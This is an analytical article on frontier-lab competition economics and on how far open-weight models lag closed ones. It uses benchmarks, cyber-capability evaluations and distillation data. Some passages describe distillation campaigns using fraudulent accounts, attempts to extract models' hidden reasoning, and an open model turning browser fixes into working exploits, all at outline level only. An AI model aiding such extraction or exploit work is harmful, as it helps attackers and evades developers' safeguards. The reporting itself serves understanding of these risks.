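# Will frontier AI labs keep racing when open-weight models are close behind?

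## What is the race, and why might open-weight models end it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies release stronger models every few months, tend to spend more on each generation, and watch one another closely. People call this a race. Their best models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or a licensed partner.

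An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. A lab that pays to develop a new model can therefore expect a free and roughly equal one within six months. A lead that short may not justify the expense, but it isn't obvious that labs would stop paying for it.

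### What anyone can download

The download is a very large file containing the model's weights, or parameters. These are the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that make up a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that people who use a closed model never possess it, while people who have the weights and enough hardware can run the model in private.

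Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and the developer cannot take the file back. Licence terms give the developer only weak control over how the model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions that Meta's models allegedly served Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

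News reports often call these models open-source, but most are not, because open source would mean publishing the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had no motive to undercount releases that did. A company needs only the weights to sell access to somebody else's model. But it cannot work out from the weights alone how to build the next model, so it still depends on whoever trains that one.

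Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that distillation takes much less compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) than training from scratch, and that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic sells closed models and has an obvious interest in the matter, as do the technology companies that signed an open letter defending open weights that same month. The software developer Simon Willison noted with some surprise that the letter endorsed distillation as an ordinary and widely used technique.

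### From LLaMA to Ergo

Most of the dates below come from *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models. The comparisons for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3 use a four-benchmark composite by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro uses a score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that score on the day the model went on sale.

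| Weights released | Model | Developer | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Helped make open weights popular |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 39.9 points, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | Within 1.5 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Comparable to a closed OpenAI model of early 2025 |
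| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | A frontier lab's own open release, below its best closed models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Close to the leading American models |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | Ahead of the previous closed generation on Amazon's own coding test |

Open-weight models have had to catch up more than once. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead again within months of R1's release in 2025, and DeepSeek then updated R1 and nearly caught up again.

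Doubts about the race grew louder with the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building what users see on a web page), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4% the next day, though MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes K3 as adding to a selloff in technology shares rather than causing it alone.

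K3.1 Pro followed about three months later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with a much larger second stage of training on top. Moonshot sold access from 23 October and put the weights online about two weeks later, so even an open-weight developer keeps a short period when only it can host its newest model.

How close open-weight models are to the frontier depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 on one public coding benchmark, above Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. But on Amazon's own test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6.

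### Paying once, and paying per use

Making a model and running it are separate expenses, and the whole puzzle turns on the difference.

A developer pays to create a model before any customer pays to use it, and the cost goes well beyond the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes that run as only the last step of a long and expensive exploration, in which companies spend heavily on compute for experiments at various scales. A follower might be able to skip some of this work by learning from the leaders. Epoch AI looked for such a saving in the accounts of two Chinese developers and found that MiniMax's figures were consistent with it but Z.ai's were not.

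Running a model, called inference, costs money every time somebody uses it. Sellers usually charge per million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A company that downloads a model pays to run it but not to train it. Amodei concedes that open-weight models "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them".

An example with invented figures shows how an open-weight model can push down a lab's price. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion developing a model, and serving a million tokens costs $2. If it charges $10, it keeps $8 and breaks even after selling 375 trillion tokens. Then a hosting company starts serving an equally good open-weight model, also at a cost of $2. The host has no development cost to recover, so it can charge $3.33 and still keep 40% of the price. If the lab has to match that price, it keeps $1.33 per million tokens and must sell six times as many to break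 even. Wing's *Kimi* (2026) gives estimates for the real market that are close to the margins in this example, 80% for the lab and 40% for the host, but Wing is a venture capital firm and its estimates are not audited accounts.

Many companies could host open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI, and Google's and Meta's labs, it probably used less than half. The capacity available elsewhere gives developers that are short of chips a reason to publish their weights. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough hardware to meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights let such a company use computing capacity that others have already built while it continues to sell its own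 access.

Hardware requirements and licence terms still limit who can host some open-weight models. K3.1 Pro activates only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, which holds down the cost of each answer, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but a host must still store all of them. Few firms will do this in-house. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and developers named infrastructure costs as the obstacle most often. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone sell access, but K3's requires hosting services with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, so Moonshot can claim a share from them.

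The actual price gap is smaller than the invented one. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Developers of open-weight models also have to pay for training, and DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6 in August 2026.

### Three things that racing can mean

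People can't settle whether the labs will "keep racing" if one person means budgets and another means recklessness. An outsider can check three separate things.

One is spending on training, including the experiments that come before the final run. Published totals are a poor guide to it because they mix the cost of building the next model with the cost of serving the current one. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute will serve customers, so a lab could triple its total without spending more on training.

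Another measure of the race is how fast capability rises. One way to track this is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Capability doesn't always rise in line with spending, because a better method can improve a model at little cost and a large budget can produce less improvement than expected.

The last is a lab's willingness to delay a model for safety, either by holding back a finished system or by slowing the training of the next one, knowing that a rival may overtake it. This is the hardest to observe, because companies postpone products for many reasons and rarely publish the real one. Statements of intent help a little. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not take up pacing on its own. Pacing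 means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without stopping development.

A lab that spends enormously but waits months before each release could well be safer than one that cuts its budget but rushes whatever it still builds. If we measured the race by spending, though, the first lab would seem to be racing harder.

### Who pays for the next model?

The day after K3 appeared, Hawley (2026) asked in *Kimi K3's 2.8T Open Model Exposes the Fragile Economics* who would pay for the data centers being built to run Claude and GPT if a free model can match them. The same question applies to the next training run, and it has two simple, opposing answers.

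One argument is that the labs will stop racing because open-weight models will take away their profit. Customers would move to the cheaper models, prices would fall towards the cost of running a model, and nothing would be left to repay the cost of training, so investors would stop funding the labs. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). There are signs of switching. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights. However, OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from a lab, and its users have already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

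Lost profit may not lead labs to train less, either. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has signed commitments for roughly $800 billion of compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company must pay even if its customers leave. But a company that has to pay for the chips anyway saves little by leaving them idle, and training a better model is one of the few uses that might win the customers back.

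The other answer is that the labs speed up, because they make money only while they are ahead. Any fixed level of ability loses its value quickly. Mozilla reports that the list price of the cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. A lab can charge a premium for a model only until a free equivalent arrives, so it needs another model ready by then. Anthropic's prospectus comes close to this reasoning. Mowshowitz summarizes the core of its business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does a growing share of the research behind the next AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

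This second account holds only if the premium for being ahead covers the cost of each new model, and that has to be shown separately. If each model costs more than the last and the lead doesn't get longer, eventually even a lab that wins every round loses money, and the labs stop after all. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), calls the long-term course of open models more a question of economics than of ability. Closed labs have to weigh the value of a few months' lead against the cost of staying ahead for the next few. Economists have argued over this kind of calculation in other industries for decades.

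This calculation matters for safety as well as for budgets. If the profit is already gone, a lab gives up little by holding a model back for more testing. If a lab profits only while it is ahead, and followers advance on their own schedule, two extra months of testing use up half of a four-month lead over free models. Followers who depend on distilling the released model cannot start until it is out, so the lab still gets its full four months, but later, unless another frontier lab releases a comparable model first.

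## How far behind are open-weight models?

The four-month lead in that example is Epoch AI's average for early 2026. Other estimates range from about two to seven months, partly because researchers test different skills and partly because they disagree about when a follower has caught up.

### Counting back from a score

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on the same test, then counting the time between the two releases. Raschka did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka dated each open-weight model from the day its weights became public and compared it only with closed models that the public could use.

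| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

There is no obvious trend in these numbers, and they slightly understate the lag of open-weight models because they measure it on release day, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counting from that date instead of 4 November would give a lag of 52 days.

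This method can measure how far behind open-weight models are only after they have caught up. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Nobody knows yet how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows a longer lag, and people often misread it. According to Epoch AI, the best closed score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point gap equals a lag of about 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12), and an 8-point gap equals about 6.9 months. But Mozilla puts the gap at 5 points on 1 September 2026 and then cites Epoch's average as "8 points, about four months", which is closer to the lag for 5 points.

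Mozilla copied the figures correctly, but Epoch AI calculated the gap in points and the gap in months differently. For the gap in points, it averaged the daily difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For the gap in months, it allowed for error in the index scores by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model could count as level even if it was probably still worse.

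When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, which is close to what the conversion gives. The remaining month's difference may arise only because closed models improve in uneven steps, while the conversion assumes a steady 14 points a year. So an open-weight model is no longer clearly worse after roughly four months, and is probably as good after six. Raschka's method has no such allowance, so six months is the fairer comparison.

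These figures are imprecise for any single model, as Kimi K3 shows. K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days before K3 went on sale, whereas the lag is 95 days on Raschka's index. Epoch's 90% range for K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7. Closed models reached the top of that range 84 days before K3 went on sale and the bottom 217 days before, so the lag is uncertain by more than four months even if the closed models' own scores are exact.

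Converting points into months also understates the lag when the frontier stalls. The best closed score rose only from 161.7 to 162.5 between late April and the end of August. K3 was therefore only five points behind on 1 September, which converts to 4.3 months, but a closed model had first beaten its score almost six months earlier.

### Long tasks and cyberattacks

Mozilla also estimated the lag from data by METR, a research group that measures how long a task an AI system can complete. METR rates each task by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla's fit puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and the closed horizon is about 1.74 times as long. With Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, the matching open-weight horizon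 would be about seven. (Mozilla draws the line at eight.)

In the same fit, open-weight horizons double every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead. I wouldn't put much weight on that projection, because Mozilla calls its own calculation a simplified reproduction and Epoch's average gap widened from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026).

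Researchers have studied the lag most closely in cybersecurity, because it indicates how long defenders have to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index built only from security tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

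Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag for an earlier model, GLM-5.2. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models during most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month estimate comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry an attack through dozens of steps. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, but the result fits Mozilla's finding that closed models still have an edge on long jobs.

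A model can score well on general tests and still lag on security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by the British and American governments' testing centres, found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In a test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

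K3.1 Pro has since done better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months later. That lag is more than twice the 64 days Raschka found for the same model's general ability.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, also puts the gap at five months, measured from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to the arrival of GLM-5.3. It describes the two models as similarly strong at building attacks. Epoch scores GLM-5.3 lower, at 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so Epoch's and AISI's figures are the better guide.

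### The gap can open again

SemiAnalysis argues that a single trend line is the wrong way to look at the gap between open-weight and closed models. In its account, a closed lab discovers a new technique and jumps ahead, then rivals work out what it did and copy it. This has happened three times: with the early growth of language models, with reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, and with agents that carry out long jobs using software tools. SemiAnalysis chose tests typical of each era and measured how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model.

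| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era. Epoch's index provides some independent support for the idea of eras, since it rose by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 a year once reasoning models arrived. The evidence for halving is much weaker, because it rests on three cases and depends on which closed model is the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.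 By that measure, the catching-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than a halving.

Frontier labs also release models much more often than before. Dividing the catching-up time by the average time between releases gives about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. On that count, open-weight developers have stayed two or three frontier releases behind throughout, and the lag in months has shrunk because releases come faster.

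The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Raschka's 71-day gap for Llama 3.1 runs from the release of GPT-4o, so the two models were about level on that index. On SemiAnalysis's tests, Llama 3.1 scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, and no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3, five months after Llama 3.1.

If SemiAnalysis is right about the cycle, the lag may be short today partly because the current era is well advanced, and the next technique would widen it again. Fable 5.2 might be an early sign of a new era. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 on Epoch's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but one model is not enough evidence to distinguish a new era from a good release.

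### What the scores leave out

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers tune them more to the public ones. Open-weight models have also done worse on unfamiliar tasks. They were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

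Mozilla, which favours open models, found large gaps too. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its answer about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. SemiAnalysis's staff still use Fable 5 every day, although K3 scores higher on their composite. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, so some of what customers pay for isn't in the weights.

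The lag also looks too short because labs can finish training closed models months before releasing them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. SemiAnalysis assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model underlying Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, so on this assumption Anthropic had Mythos more than nine months before Ergo came out. The true gap is probably smaller, because Amazon must also have finished Ergo some time before releasing it.

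Other factors make the lag look longer than it is. A closed model's head start doesn't matter to a customer who only has tasks that an open-weight model can also do reliably. On security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI also says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so its tests probably understate their abilities slightly.

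### Which lag matters for what

The lag that matters for revenue is the lag on work customers pay for, which ranges from close to zero for website code to what may be well over six months for long professional jobs. Many buyers don't need an equally good model and may switch to an open-weight one if it is cheaper and not clearly worse. Epoch's lenient estimate of four months is therefore a reasonable starting point for ordinary work, but the stricter estimate of six months is more realistic where mistakes are expensive.

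General scores are a poor guide to misuse risk, and the lag of four to seven months in the security tests is more useful. Defenders should plan for four months, because preparing too early does them less harm than preparing too late. Those months run from when defenders first get access to a dangerous ability, which can be before the public does, as when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when Epoch's researchers used it to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

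In research, a lab's lead is the gap between its best internal model and the best model its rivals can download. This lead begins before release, because the lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Outsiders can't measure the lead without knowing when the model finished training, and labs seldom publish that date.

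## How do open-weight developers stay close, and can they continue?

Most open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier with far less compute than the leading labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers with less compute can try to keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models.

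Any of these can improve a follower's models, but it narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method halves the compute everyone needs, a leader with ten times the follower's compute still has ten times as much.

### Inventing and copying

A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to use less computing power. DeepSeek developed a more efficient version of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another. It also found a more efficient way to do reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. A small developer can also try riskier methods because a failed training run costs it less.

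But researchers need compute to find out whether a method works, and some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The leaders also pay better. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks the leaders are, if anything, more likely to invent new methods, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It concedes that a smaller lab might have been able to make the same discoveries.

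Followers have a better record at copying. In 2020 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, and within seven months a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from only a rough description of the design. RoseTTAFold used about half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1 used about a tenth as much compute as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

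However, leading labs can also copy followers, and the easiest rival to copy is one that publishes its work. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep advancing during those months. Followers that copy also still bear most of the cost of experiments, as the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold gap.

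### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because a leader has no stronger rival to learn from. Leaders do distil their own models, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes as a routine way to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. But this doesn't advance the frontier.

DeepSeek ran the clearest public experiment in passing one model's skills on to another. It trained several sizes of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on about 800,000 worked examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to give them the skills of its own R1 model. The AIME and MATH benchmarks consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers.

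| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored about 90% as high as its teacher on AIME, though it uses nearly as many parameters per token. The smallest did respectably on MATH but lost most of the teacher's performance on the other benchmarks. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

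How much compute distillation saves depends on the skill. Epoch AI estimates that it cut the compute for pre-training (the first, general stage of training) needed to reach a given score on GPQA, a science benchmark, by several times, and on MATH by several orders of magnitude. A company that wants a broadly useful model can't count on savings as large as those for MATH. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled from GPT-5, probably has several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

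Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy, but guesses from it that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold without fully closing a tenfold gap. A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the leading open-weight developers distil. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million of them. At 10,000 tokens each, MiniMax's share alone would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. OpenAI has tied part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered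 no hard evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit if customers and lawmakers think their cheaper rivals are copying them.

### If the leader stops, or hides its work

A developer that relies on distillation can get close to the frontier but can't easily pass it, because it learns mostly what the leader's model can already do. A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates how close it can get.

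Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently a developer's methods use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold every year and the follower always has a tenth as much. The follower trails by exactly a year. If distillation quadruples the follower's effective compute, it has 40% of the leader's and trails by about 4.8 months (12 × log₁₀ 2.5). The lag stays at 4.8 months as long as effective compute grows at the same rate for both.

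If the leader withholds its new models, the follower loses the fourfold bonus and its lag drifts back towards a year. If the leader instead stops training, the follower catches up after 4.8 months and then has no stronger model to learn from. The follower's unaided compute doesn't reach the leader's level until a year after the stop, so it makes no progress for about seven months.

The real wait could be longer, because some of the follower's growth comes from methods it copies from the leader, and that part would stop. It could also be shorter, because a developer that already has a good distilled model can improve it with reinforcement learning instead of starting again.

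Followers seem able to make a good deal of progress on their own. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index but went on sale only 52 days after it, which left little time to collect Fable 5.1's outputs and train on them. Moonshot probably relied more on earlier models and its own second stage of training.

The leading labs have also begun to hide more of the reasoning that their models write out before answering, which distillers particularly want. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article on Anthropic's defences, that the company found a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

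Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Whether that is enough depends on the true figure. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would have left it 10 billion, still more than DeepSeek used for the Qwen models. A 99% cut would have left it 1 billion.

OpenAI has fixed a similar weakness. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

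These defences work poorly if only some labs adopt them, since a distiller can switch to a less protected model. They also cost money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. A lab that needs the revenue has a reason to keep serving them.

Chinese developers are unlikely to solve the problem just by buying more chips. In April, Epoch AI doubted that the gap between American and Chinese AI would narrow much within two or three years, because of American export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Chinese labs can still rent chips abroad or smuggle them. Even if the compute gap stays the same, the leading labs may pull further ahead by using their best models for research.

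But some open-weight developers have plenty of compute, including Meta and Amazon, which both published large models in late 2026. Whether companies like these continue depends on whether they have a good enough reason to give a model away.

### Giving away the second-best model

Nathan Lambert expects fewer companies to release open-weight models near the frontier, and more to release small models that others can adapt. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published by Interconnects in April 2026, he argues that a competitive model is coming to cost billions of dollars to train instead of millions. Developers also give up more potential profit by publishing their best models as those models become more capable. Lambert thought Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai would feel the pressure first, because their ability to fund ever larger training runs already looked precarious.

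Between October and December, Meta, Amazon, France's Mistral and the American startup Reflection AI all announced large open-weight models. Meta's conduct fits much of Lambert's argument, although these later announcements seem at first to contradict it.

Meta has changed course twice in 2026. It had published the Llama models since 2023, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay calling open source the path forward for AI. But in April it kept its new Muse Spark model closed (Fortune, 2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of a larger model. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, reassure investors, and win political support as an American alternative to Chinese developers.

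Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, in October, with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier and wants to keep it proprietary.

Meta's open model, Muse Spark Open, is considerably further from the frontier than its closed model, Muse Wonder. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August. Meta could have released the weights of a model near the frontier but chose one further back, so at least part of the lag is a business decision that Meta could reverse.

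Alibaba has worked this way for longer. Epoch AI reports that since mid-2024 the company has published most of its models but kept the best ones closed. Alderson adds in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba increasingly offers new models first, or only, through its paid service. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success.

The companies with the strongest reasons to publish open models make their money from something else. Lambert says the supporters of open models include large companies that want to "commoditize their complements", meaning to lower the price of whatever customers use with the companies' own products. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies can run good models. Amazon rents out computing power and designs its own chips. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Podcast #21* that Amazon's chief executive has also told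 investors that customers want an open model they can control and worry about depending on China.

Even these motives could change. Amazon shut its advanced AI lab in July and released Ergo in December, to general surprise. Interconnects gives three reasons why Nvidia might pull back. Its models could become good enough to annoy its biggest customers, which are frontier labs. Those customers could start making their own chips, depriving Nvidia of the profits that pay for its models. Or Nvidia could become so good at building models that it decides to keep the best one to itself.

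Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral have no comparable second business, so they need to earn money from their models. Mistral restricts commercial use of some of its models. Moonshot asks large hosting companies for a share of their revenue, and Meta and Amazon now use similar licences. Lambert says a crucial question is whether such deals bring in enough money to sustain these releases.

Developers may struggle to enforce their licence terms, many of which no court has tested. Some licences require products to display the model's name, but almost nobody has complied. Competition from America may also hurt the Chinese startups. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

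Meta's licence seems hard to reconcile with its position on distillation. Zuckerberg has defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. But the licence's conditions also cover Muse Spark Open's outputs, and Lambert thinks this makes it unclear whether other developers can train on them without legal risk.

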